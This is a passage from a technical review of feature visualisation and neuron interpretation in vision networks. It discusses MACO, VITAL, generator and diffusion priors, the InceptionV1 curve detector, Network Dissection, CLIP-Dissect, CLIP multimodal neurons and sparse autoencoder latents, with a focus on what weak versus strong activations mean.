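Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 classes in each of three networks. Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to 48% to 97% of the MACO pictures, depending on the pair of networks, and to 20% to 64% of the others. MACO also scored slightly better on FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images (lower is closer), with 231 against 250 on FlexiViT. In a study with 174 people, MACO pictures helped participants predict which of two images would activate a unit more.

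Fixing the spectrum also limits which images MACO can produce. A photograph of wire mesh has an especially strong wave at a particular frequency, which the average photograph lacks, so a unit that responds to mesh may need an image that MACO cannot produce. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and that realism alone does not make an image a good explanation. MACO remains in use, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to groups of neurons that contributed to a prediction.

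### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Even without noise, many optimised images repeat one fragment, such as a dog's eye, across the whole image, because each extra copy adds to a channel's total activation. *VITAL* avoids this by matching the image's activations to their distribution in about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the photograph patches that activate it most.

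The comparison sorts each channel's activations by size. Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 7, 9 and 8 at four positions of the synthetic image, and the sorted activations of the references average 0, 1, 2 and 8. Sorting the first set gives 7, 8, 9 and 9. The squared differences are 49, 49, 49 and 1, with an average of 37. To reduce this average, the optimiser has to lower the response at three of the positions and leave one strong response, which can be anywhere in the image.

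The patches that activate a unit most strongly also contain things that don't affect it, such as the grass around a bird when the unit detects beaks. For units inside the network, *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, so that features with little influence on the unit have little effect on the match. An attribution method computes this score by passing the unit's response back through the layers. The same weighting can make the picture of a whole class harder to recognise. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, which are apparently what the classifier relies on.

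The results for ResNet50 look very strong. The last column shows how often a synthetic image activated an inner unit more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate that unit most, averaged over 90 units.

| Images | ResNet50 names the intended class | CLIP names the intended class | Beats a top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 31% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 26% |
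| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 56% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

In a study with 58 people, participants also gave VITAL higher scores than the other methods and described its pictures more accurately.

A high class score shows that the picture resembles a zebra, which the method was designed to achieve. It is weaker evidence of how the network represents zebras, because photographs of zebras helped to shape the picture.

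The last column is odder, because VITAL does not maximise activation and still beats two methods that do. Perhaps those two were poorly set up for the test, since both were optimised on small crops and the test may have used the whole image. The class results for MACO are also hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues. Their MACO images did better on other networks than these did on the network they were made for. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so MACO may be sensitive to such details.

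*VITAL* also reports failures. Complex scenes such as "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance" were hard to interpret, and a Persian cat came out with an unrealistic structure. People were not confident about the pictures of inner units.

### Learned priors

The strongest regularisers use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, which turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. They took a generator trained to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of a layer in CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. A further network had learned to tell the rebuilt images from real ones, and training pushed the generator to fool it, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). To visualise a unit, they looked for the code that maximises

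f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs from the unit back to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. The generator has learned to produce photograph-like images, so the optimisation mostly cannot produce pixel noise. Keeping each number in the code within a range typical of real images also improved the pictures substantially.

The pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones, but their quality depended on the generator. It was best when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. ResNet's pictures may be worse because the generator suits it less well, not because its units are less meaningful. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that gradients pass less easily through deeper networks. The method also drew faces badly.

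Nguyen and colleagues give a good argument for synthetic images in general, but it is much weaker for the method they propose. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may or may not be responding to the grass. If an image synthesised for the unit also contains grass, we can be more confident that it is. But their method uses a generator, and one trained on photographs of lawn mowers may put grass around a lawn mower whether or not the unit responds to it.

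The central trade-off in feature visualisation is that a stronger prior gives a more natural picture but makes it less clear what came from the network. Without a prior, the image comes entirely from optimising the unit, but it is unreadable. When the prior is strong, a detail may be there because the unit responds to it or because photographs usually contain it. Part of the composition may also come from the starting image, as in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's method, which begins optimisation from a picture that the image generator produced with the chosen feature already turned up.

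### EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS, a diffusion-based method from Zhou and colleagues, measures the unit's activation at each stage on the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image. It uses the gradient of that activation to push the image towards higher activation, and stops pushing once the activation passes a chosen cap. Generating one image took 96 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 48 seconds for the MACO baseline. Searching all of ImageNet for the photographs that most strongly activate the unit took 4,252 seconds.

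Zhou and colleagues scored images for 100 DINOv3 latents with two automatic measures of image quality. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP and 6.78 on NRQM, compared with 0.42 and 4.49 for the MACO baseline. Both measures rate how good an image looks, regardless of the unit it is meant to visualise. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, which is surely a poor prior for a latent that responds to, say, mesh. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48, but the NRQM score barely changed, at 6.74.

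The human ratings are better evidence, but less clear than they first appear. The averages given earlier (2.92 and 1.92) match the detailed results for only three of the four raters. With all four, the averages are 2.88 and 2.02. One rater, whose scores were 3.57 and 1.02, accounts for most of the gap. The other three preferred EnergyDPS by 0.13 to 0.42 points on the four-point scale. The baseline is also uncertain, because the appendix describes it as optimising pixels directly, whereas MACO optimises phases.

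Another of their experiments shows how much a prior can shape the image. They held the activation of one latent at about 16 to 18 while also pushing the image towards a caption describing a great white shark. As they strengthened this second push, the content of the images changed greatly while the activation stayed nearly the same. Very different images can evidently produce the same strong activation in this latent, and which of them we see depends on whatever else guides the process. Here that was the caption, but ordinarily it is the diffusion model's learned bias towards typical photographs, which is harder to notice because the results look natural.

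The target activation also affects what the image shows. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one latent at increasing levels of activation. At weaker activations, the images showed green surfaces with painted lines, like a tennis court, often with no ball. At the strongest activations, they all contained a tennis ball, on more varied backgrounds. Someone who saw only the maximised image would probably have called the latent a ball detector and missed the court, though this is a single hand-picked case.

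## Checking one unit against real images at every activation level

A maximised image shows only the top end of a unit's range. Finding out what the unit does at lower activations requires looking at real images from every level. Cammarata and colleagues did this for channel 3b:379, one of ten curve detectors in module 3b of InceptionV1. They expected to spend a week on the ten channels but spent months. Gorton describes curve detectors as probably the best characterised neurons in the network.

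They chose curves partly because some researchers doubted that the parts of a network respond to anything people can name. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only a little more complicated than an edge. A program can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and module 3b is close enough to the pixels that one can trace its inputs all the way back.

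### Sampling the whole range

Cammarata and colleagues recorded the channel's pre-activation across ImageNet and then drew image patches at random from different activation levels. An ordinary random sample would have included very few strong activations. The channel fires in only 11% of cases, and above zero the distribution is roughly exponential, so the number of patches falls by about the same factor with each equal increase in activation. For example, if half of the patches that reach 100 also reach 170, about half of those reach 240.

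| Pre-activation | What the patches show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves like the one in the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | mostly straight lines or no arc at all, with some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

Most of this channel's weak responses are therefore to poorer versions of whatever causes its strong ones. The maximised image is a fair guide to the rest of the channel's positive range, although we could not have known this from that image alone.

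Gorton samples sparse autoencoder latents in a similar way, taking random images from ten equal intervals between zero and the latent's highest activation. For a channel, starting at zero would leave out the opposing curves, because their activations are negative.

Negative values may be worth studying even though the ReLU removes them. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined the same channel and suggest that its negative weights stop it from firing when a patch contains both something that excites it and something that inhibits it. To find such patches, they split the preceding layer's contributions into a positive total and a negative total.

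The split distinguishes two kinds of patch that both give a pre-activation near zero. A patch of plain colour contributes almost nothing in either direction. In another patch, a curve of the right orientation might contribute 300 while an opposing curve elsewhere contributes −290, leaving only 10. Hamblin and colleagues also confirmed that opposing curves inhibit the channel most, but found that in later layers the most inhibiting images often had no visible relation to the most exciting ones.

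The low end of the range may matter more in the brain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) runs 1.2 million ImageNet images through a model that predicts the responses of individual neurons in monkey visual cortex. It scales all the images to the same overall strength, so that contrast does not decide the ranking, and collects those with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron. Many of these neurons fire at a raised rate even at rest, so an image can lower the rate and other neurons can detect the drop, whereas a ReLU channel already at zero cannot signal a further decrease.

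### Labelling images by hand

Anyone who looks through patches sorted by activation, already expecting curves, will probably find them. Nick Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each bin of activations 100 wide, and there were four labels:

- *Curve*: a curve with an orientation similar to the feature visualisation, crossing most of the image.
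- *Imperfect curve*: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc.
- *Opposing curve*: a curve turned by more than 45 degrees from the feature visualisation.
- *Unrelated*: no curve.

The labels matched the activations well. But many images that activated the channel received neither of the first two labels, so either the channel was responding to something else or the labeller missed some curves.

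Cammarata could not see the activations while labelling, so knowing that an image had scored highly could not lead him to call it a curve. He could still have been biased in other ways, because he was an author of the study, knew the hypothesis, and worked with labels defined by the channel's own feature visualisation. He also reported that looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages, and that he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. Nobody else labelled the same images, so we can't tell how far two people would agree on what counts as an imperfect curve. A second labeller from outside the project would have been useful and required little extra work.

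### How much should a weak activation count?

Taking equal numbers from each bin makes strong activations look far more common than they are. In a plot of the true frequencies, they are too rare to see, and most of the images labelled as curves produce weak activations or none. Of every 1,000 patches, 890 don't activate the unit. If 1% of those contain a curve, or the labeller wrongly thinks they do, that makes about nine curves, which could easily outnumber all the strong activations in the sample.

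Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They also question whether frequency is the right measure, because an activation of 5 passes much less to the next layer than an activation of 500. They instead multiply each activation level by its probability. These products add up to the average activation, or expected value, so each product is that level's contribution to the average.

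The effect is easy to calculate for an invented channel whose nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. A fraction e^(−a/100) of these activations exceed a, and they supply a fraction (1 + a/100)e^(−a/100) of the total. For example, 5% of the activations exceed 300, and they supply 20% of the total. The last column below shows the result of weighting by the square of the activation instead.

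| Activation | Share of firings | Share of total activation | Share of total squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 100 to 300 | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Above 300 | 5% | 20% | 42% |

Suppose curves make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the images in the three ranges. They then account for 27% of firings, 47% of total activation and 64% of squared activation. These last three percentages come from the same channel and labels, so a percentage like this means little unless you know the weighting.

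Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real channel's expected value. Cammarata and colleagues think this is consistent with a curve detector, and that the remainder comes from labelling errors and noisy images that make the channel misfire. They call the measure conservative because strong activations may matter even more than it assumes. For instance, a max-pooling step follows module 3b and passes on only the largest value in each window. But 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the labels alone cannot confirm that explanation.

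*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the same weighting for a sparse autoencoder latent that responds to Arabic script in a small language model. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the pieces of text that barely activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it above 5. Emphasising strong activations was better justified for this model than for InceptionV1, because it had a single layer and a latent's effect on the output was close to proportional to its activation. InceptionV1 has many layers after 3b, so the weighting is only a reasonable guess for that network.

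Contribution to expected value also ignores missed curves. A curve that produces no activation adds zero to the total, so a channel could miss most curves and still score 100%. A precision-recall curve would have counted the misses, but Cammarata and colleagues did not publish one because they expected it to be dominated by labelling errors among the images that did not activate the channel. Bricken and colleagues checked for misses separately and found that their latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fired instead.

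This bears on whether a unit should be called a "detector". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on units in AlexNet, another early convolutional network. They found that even the most selective units missed many examples of their supposed object, fired for many other things, or did both. For 3b:379, there is good evidence that strong activations indicate curves, but much weaker evidence that the unit fires strongly whenever a curve is present.

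### What in the image caused the response?

Cammarata and colleagues used attribution to explain why some images activated the unit without having a curve label. A channel's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so each term in the sum can be treated as one input's contribution. For example, if three channels in the previous layer have activations of 5, 2 and 4 and weights of 30, −10 and 0, they contribute 150, −20 and 0. With a bias of −50, the pre-activation is 80.

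This is slightly too simple for InceptionV1. Module 3b first reduces the number of channels from 3a with filters of width 1, then applies the width-5 filters that produce 3b:379. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of another family of channels, handles the same kind of step by multiplying the two sets of weights together. This leaves out the ReLU between them, so the contributions are approximate. Hamblin and colleagues use gradients instead of the weights.

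A list of contributions from hundreds of channels is unreadable, so Cammarata and colleagues turned it into an image. They took the absolute value of every contribution at every position, then used activation maximisation to find an image that activates the channels of 3a in those proportions. The result is a grey drawing of what influenced 3b:379 in the patch. For many of the images without a curve label, the drawing showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that in these cases the channel was a "superhuman curve detector".

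That may be right, but the drawings probably make the curves look more important than they were. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a curve in the drawing may have inhibited the channel. The drawing also doesn't show how strong the contributions were. Doubling all of them leaves the best image of a given size unchanged, so a faint curve can come out as boldly as a clear one. The weights of 3b:379 also favour channels in 3a that respond to curves and lines, so some curve-like marks might appear whatever the patch contained. One could test this by making the same drawings for patches that don't activate the channel, or with the weights shuffled.

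Hamblin and colleagues avoid the first two problems. They display positive and negative contributions in different colours and use one colour scale for all images, so a patch of plain colour produces an empty map.

### Testing the channel with drawn curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the orientation or radius of the curves in them, and clear curves are rare. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves, a method they borrowed from neuroscience. They varied the orientation and radius of a single curve and recorded the activation for each combination. The curves that resembled the feature visualisation produced the strongest activations, up to 24 standard deviations above the channel's average on the dataset.

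This channel's activations are mostly zeros with a long tail, so very high values are far more common than under a bell curve, where a value 24 standard deviations above the average would essentially never occur in a photograph. If 89% of activations are zero and the rest follow an exponential distribution, about one position in 570,000 would reach that value. Module 3b has 784 positions per image, so that is about one position in every 730 photographs. On this rough estimate, the drawings activate the channel very strongly, but probably within the range of real images.

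The drawings also showed that the response hardly depended on colour or on whether the shape was filled in, and that the channel tolerated a wide range of radii. Tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations, because a curve contains more orientations as it tightens, from one in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

A straight edge at the right orientation also produced a partial response, so the channel might respond to any shape with that orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this by drawing two straight lines that meet at an angle. The channel responded when either line matched the orientation of its preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole angle did. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest response rose at each stage. This is good evidence that the channel responds to curvature as well as orientation, and it explains why edges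 and angles activate it weakly.

In the same experiment, barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations, so an image with a weak activation may contain almost the same curve as one with a strong activation. Across many photographs, activation tracks how good the curve is, but the difference between any two images may come from incidental differences in a few pixels. Cammarata and colleagues varied only two properties, and they expect worse surprises among the thousands of other ways to alter an image.

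To study orientation in real images, they rotated photographs that activated the curve detectors and plotted each channel's response against the angle, producing a tuning curve. Each channel's curve had a single hump around its own orientation, and as one channel's response fell, the next one's rose. Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test on sparse autoencoder latents and found similar humps. Gorton also found that a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in its normalisation layers, enough to change its behaviour significantly, so anyone who repeats these measurements should first check that the network is the same one.

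*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the test to units in vision transformers. For each angle, it plots the highest activation over all patches and curvatures. The plot shows which orientations a unit can respond to, but a unit that fires for only one curvature could give the same plot as a unit that fires for all of them.

### Causality, generality and purity

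Cammarata and colleagues make three claims about their curve detectors: curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves (causality); the detectors respond to many kinds of curve (generality); and the detectors have no meaningful second function (purity).

Feature visualisation provides the first evidence that curves cause the unit to fire. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that the optimisation starts from noise, so every pixel that changed did so because it made the unit fire more strongly. This is too strong, since regularisers change pixels too, but the drawn curves also activate the channel and do not depend on a regulariser. The network's weights provide further evidence. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the earlier layers build curve detectors, then set the weights of a small network by hand to build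 them in the same way. Their artificial detectors responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the real ones do. The artificial detectors could still lack some of the real ones' behaviour on photographs, but it is hard to see how they could work at all if curves were not the cause.

The experiments on 3b:379 test only what activates the channel. Bricken and colleagues also ask that a unit's effects on later layers fit its interpretation, and they tested this by removing their latent's activation and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

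Generality holds for colour, fill and radius, subject to the fragility described above.

Purity is the hardest of the three to establish. Feature visualisation with a diversity term produced only curves, which makes a second function of similar strength unlikely, but this method would not reveal a weak one. The hand labels would not easily reveal one either, because everything without a curve was labelled "unrelated". The labeller could also miss a rare function by chance. If 1% of the images in a bin belonged to a second category and the labeller saw 50 images from that bin, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none from that category. Cammarata and colleagues conclude only that any second function would have to be rare. That seems fair for strong activations, but for weak ones the conclusion depends heavily on the attribution drawings.

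### One channel or part of a larger whole?

Even if all three claims hold, a single channel may be too small a unit to study. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve detectors all read from one continuous representation of orientation. They trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder that learns groups of directions instead of single directions. One group of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. As the curve turned through a full circle, the group's activations traced a closed loop.

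They then broke this loop down into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second and third waves help explain how a channel can be selective for orientation. A response that follows cos θ, where θ is the angle from the preferred orientation, falls to half its peak at 60 degrees, while the average of cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ does so at about 29 degrees.

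The method Fel and colleagues used was designed to find groups, so it is not surprising that it found one. The waves are better evidence. They appeared in the network's own responses before the method processed them, and when Fel and colleagues replaced the second and third waves with random noise, each accounted for only 0.04% of the variation. They think the sparse autoencoder produced the division into many separate curve latents. That criticism applies less to channels, since the network itself computes each channel and passes it through a ReLU.

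If they are right about the loop, a weak activation of 3b:379 could come from either a faint curve at the preferred orientation or a bold curve turned slightly away from it. More photographs for that channel cannot show which, but comparing the channel with its neighbours would help, because the bold curve should also strongly activate the detector for the next orientation.

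## What weak, middling and strong activations mean across many units

Studying units by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did with 3b:379, is too slow to cover a whole network. Researchers need programs to label units automatically if they are to find out how often units respond to different things at different strengths. Most such programs use only the strongest activations. The few studies that cover the rest of the range suggest that 3b:379, whose weak responses are mostly to poorer examples of curves, is more consistent across activation strengths than most units.

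### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, as the first method to label units automatically. It relies on Broden, a dataset in which every pixel carries labels from a fixed list of concepts. For one unit, the steps are:

1. Compute the unit's activation map for every image and enlarge it to the size of the image.
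2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Mark the positions in each image where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how well the marked positions overlap with the concept's pixels.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ_x |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ_x |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of marked positions in image x, L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars count positions. Suppose the unit marks 500 positions across the dataset, "dog" covers 1,500, and 200 positions are in both. The union is then 1,800 positions, and the IoU is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

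That score is easy to reach for some concepts and impossible for others. If the marked positions and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% of either area is enough, so a "dog detector" could have more than nine tenths of its strongest activations on other things. But if sky fills a fifth of the dataset's pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.025 for "sky", even if every marked position lies on sky.

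Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method in 2020 with compositional explanations, which replace the single concept with a logical formula such as "street AND NOT car". The program builds the formula one term at a time, keeping several of the best candidates at each stage. Formulas score somewhat higher than single concepts, but a longer formula can raise the IoU without describing the unit any better. Both methods discard 99.5% of the unit's activations before the search begins.

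### A separate label for each range

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the same search to the whole range of activations. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges using K-means, an algorithm that groups similar numbers. For each range, they marked the positions whose activation fell inside it and looked for the three-term formula with the highest IoU. Ruling out poor formulas early cut the time for one search from over an hour per unit to under two minutes.

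La Rosa and colleagues' main experiment used the last layer of ResNet18, trained to recognise scenes, and ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects. In the lowest activation range, most units got labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few labels kept recurring. They then ran the search on untrained networks and found similar labels in all five ranges. They therefore treat these labels as defaults that the search returns when activations are random.

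Random activations lead to such labels because the search picks whatever covers the most area, and a union of common colours covers a lot. If a range covers a random half of all positions, a formula that also covers half of them scores 0.33, while a concept that covers a tenth scores only 0.09.

| Range | Default labels, ResNet18 | Average IoU, ResNet18 | Activations that the label covers, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
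|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 54% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 33% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 25% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 22% | 5% |

The lowest range has the best IoU and the least informative labels, so IoU is no guide to which range is most meaningful.

The tested layer of DenseNet161 has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle range. In this network, the default labels are concentrated near zero, and strongly negative activations pick out specific things about as often as strongly positive ones do.

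In ResNet18, higher activation ranges tended to get more specific labels. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation, in which lower activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky and higher ones match particular objects. One unit responded to streets in every range, but the settings became more specific as activation rose.

Higher activation ranges contain fewer positions, so they mark a smaller area, which is more likely to match a small concept. This might make the labels look more specific without any change in what the unit responds to. The untrained networks are evidence against this explanation, because even their highest ranges got default labels. La Rosa and colleagues also compared equal-sized slices from the top and bottom of the range and got different categories of label. Colours and objects cover similar areas in the dataset, yet wider slices more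 often got colour labels and narrower ones object labels.

Lower activations often surrounded the object that higher ones marked, but this part of the pattern is less secure because it could partly come from enlarging the activation map. The last layer has a coarse grid, and if the program enlarges it by interpolation, a 10 next to a 0 produces intermediate values such as 7.5, 5 and 2.5. The positions with these values fall in lower ranges, and their labels describe whatever surrounds the object, although the network never computed those values.

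### How many units have unrelated labels?

La Rosa and colleagues read the labels of 128 units and judged that about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. One unit's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units when they examined only the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues note that the judgement is subjective and their numbers are only an indication.

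Some of the increase comes from checking more ranges. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing an unrelated concept, 77% of units would have at least one across four ranges and 84% across five. Real ranges are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it means the 85% figure gives no reason to think weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. The figure does suggest that a label taken from the strongest activations usually misses some of what the unit responds to.

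The labels also fit the activations only loosely. In the highest range, the average label covered only 22% of the activations it was supposed to describe, so a unit could get unrelated labels for two ranges even if it responded to much the same things in both. Photographs from each range would be better evidence than the formulas alone.

### Names that fit only the strongest images

*CLIP-Dissect* names a unit without using pixel labels. It uses CLIP to score how well each image in a collection matches each of 20,000 common English words. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best fit those activations.

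The result depends heavily on how one measures the fit. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of a ResNet50, where each unit's correct name is its class. They named 16% of the units correctly with cosine similarity, which takes every image into account, and 95% with a measure that uses only the 100 most activating images. They suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that do not strongly activate the unit.

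This is a good reason to ignore weak activations, at least when naming output units. Training pushes an output unit to respond most strongly to one class, but it puts no similar pressure on a unit in the middle of the network.

Oikarinen and Weng also checked whether their names still fit images that activate the units less strongly. For the units with the clearest names, they drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of those that activate each unit. The names tended to fit the top 0.1% well. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed quite different things, only slightly related to the name, though colour names fit better. Their main test of quality would not have revealed this, because raters saw only the ten most activating images.

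They suggest that the drift is partly due to the image collection, which has few examples of each complex concept. The ImageNet validation set, for instance, has 50 photographs of each of 1,000 classes, so each class makes up 0.1% of the total. Even if a unit detected one class perfectly, only the top 0.1% of its images would show that class, and the rest of its top 1% would show something else.

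A percentile also gives little information about activation magnitude. The image ranked 500th out of 50,000 is in the top 1%, but its activation could be nine tenths of the maximum or a hundredth of it. The higher value would mean that the unit responds strongly to something its name doesn't cover, whereas with the lower value the name may still be good. Studies of this kind should report each image's activation as well as its rank.

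Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) select images by activation strength in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, but leave out the middle range. Their program looks for a description that covers the images with at least 80% of a unit's maximum activation and excludes those with at most 20%. One unit had a maximum of 10.9, so an image with an activation of 5 played no part in choosing its label. Leaving out the middle range makes the contrast clearer, but we can't tell from the label whether the unit does something different at moderate strength.

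### Weaker associations in CLIP

The clearest examples of units whose meaning changes with activation strength come from CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units near the end of CLIP's image network that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. They sampled and labelled images in the same way as for 3b:379, and had to check millions of images to find enough at the most extreme activation levels.

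One unit responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Images connected with black and gay rights produced negative activations, but the sample contained only four of them, so Goh and colleagues collected twenty more from an image search. These produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

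Another unit responds most strongly to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "psychology". At low to middling strength, it responds to sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions. Its most negative values came from pictures of exercise, sport and music events.

Both units respond weakly to things associated with their main subject. The Donald Trump unit, for example, responds weakly to Mike Pence, who is associated with Trump rather than being a poor likeness of him, as a flattened arc is of a curve. Someone who saw only the images that produce weak activations would probably guess a broader subject, such as a political movement or low mood.

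The change is sharper in a unit that Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations are mostly for flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations are much more common and seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. On this account, the unit measures evidence for a region at every activation strength, but the kind of evidence changes.

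The boundary may be less sharp than this description implies. Goh and colleagues' plot caption also lists people of African descent among the strongest causes of activation. They write that the unit responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa, so the name they gave the unit is doubtful as well.

The case still matters when checking CLIP for bias. Someone who saw only the images that activate the unit most strongly could conclude that it detects flags and country names, and miss its response to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues call it the first neuron they had studied closely with such a distinct change between medium and strong activations. They had examined only a handful in this detail, so their work doesn't establish how common such units are.

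As with the labels for 3b:379, their plots do not show how many images of a category the unit misses. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* partly addresses this for the Trump unit by starting with chosen people and then measuring activation. Goh and colleagues searched for photographs of eleven named people giving speeches and recorded the unit's typical activation for each person. This gives a fairer picture of how the unit responds to someone who rarely appears in the dataset, although an image search may not return typical photographs.

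### Sparse autoencoder latents

What a sparse autoencoder latent responds to can also change with activation strength. One latent studied by Zhou and colleagues switched from responding to tennis courts to responding to tennis balls. In Bricken and colleagues' study, Arabic script made up only a quarter of the text that barely activated one latent.

Weak activations can also vastly outnumber strong ones. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) examines a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Of 128,000 sampled activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002. This case is extreme because the autoencoder had no penalty on active latents and no step that sets small values to zero. The paper also warns that its plots of groups of latents include only the most activating samples. If there is a long tail of weak activations, leaving it out creates an empty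 gap that looks like a real division in the data.

One remedy is to test each part of the activation range separately. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a protein-structure model. Each trial mixes four examples that activate a latent with one intruder, so guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. The test runs six trials in every activation decile that contains examples. For 61 of 141 latents, identification of the intruder was better than chance on a standard statistical test.

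The study then averages the accuracy over all of a latent's deciles and counts the latent as interpretable if the average is at least 50%. This average hides how accuracy varies with activation strength. Suppose a latent has examples in seven deciles, with perfect accuracy in the top two and 20% in the other five. It averages 43% and fails, although its strong activations have a clear meaning, while a latent with 50% accuracy in every decile passes. Reporting the accuracy for each decile would show the difference.

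### What an activation of zero can mean

An activation of zero can mean that nothing in the image affects the unit or that excitation and inhibition cancel out, as they do in some patches for unit 3b:379. Hamblin and colleagues call images with strong excitation and strong inhibition "maximally tense images".

They estimate the contribution of each activation in an earlier layer by multiplying it by the gradient of the unit's pre-activation f with respect to it. If E⁺ is the total of the positive contributions and E⁻ the total size of the negative ones, then

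f ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

A tense image has large values of both. The approximation is not guaranteed to hold in a network with many layers, so it was tested on class logits. The estimated total followed the true logit closely, except when contributions were measured from very early layers or from the pixels.

In some tense patches for 3b:379, the exciting and inhibiting curves are in different places. These patches are easy to understand, and covering the inhibiting curve should activate the channel. In other patches, excitation and inhibition come from different channels at the same position, so a heatmap marks the same spot as the cause of both.

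Superposition makes zero activations even harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two hidden units per number, or twelve in all. In networks with twelve hidden units, each input affected only its own output. When there were only ten, eight or six, the inputs had to share hidden units, so each input also excited unrelated outputs, and inhibition cancelled most of that effect. An image could therefore look tense for a unit while containing nothing relevant to it.

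They looked for signs of superposition in InceptionV1 by collecting, for 20 units in each layer, the images with the largest total contributions, counting both positive and negative ones. In deeper layers, units shared more of these images, although the images that most strongly activated each unit were nearly all different. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would images that strongly activate the whole preceding layer, because they increase the contributions to every unit.

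In early layers, E⁺ and E⁻ can often show why a unit is silent, but in deep layers, large values of both may only be a by-product of how the network stores its features.

### Are weak activations just noise?

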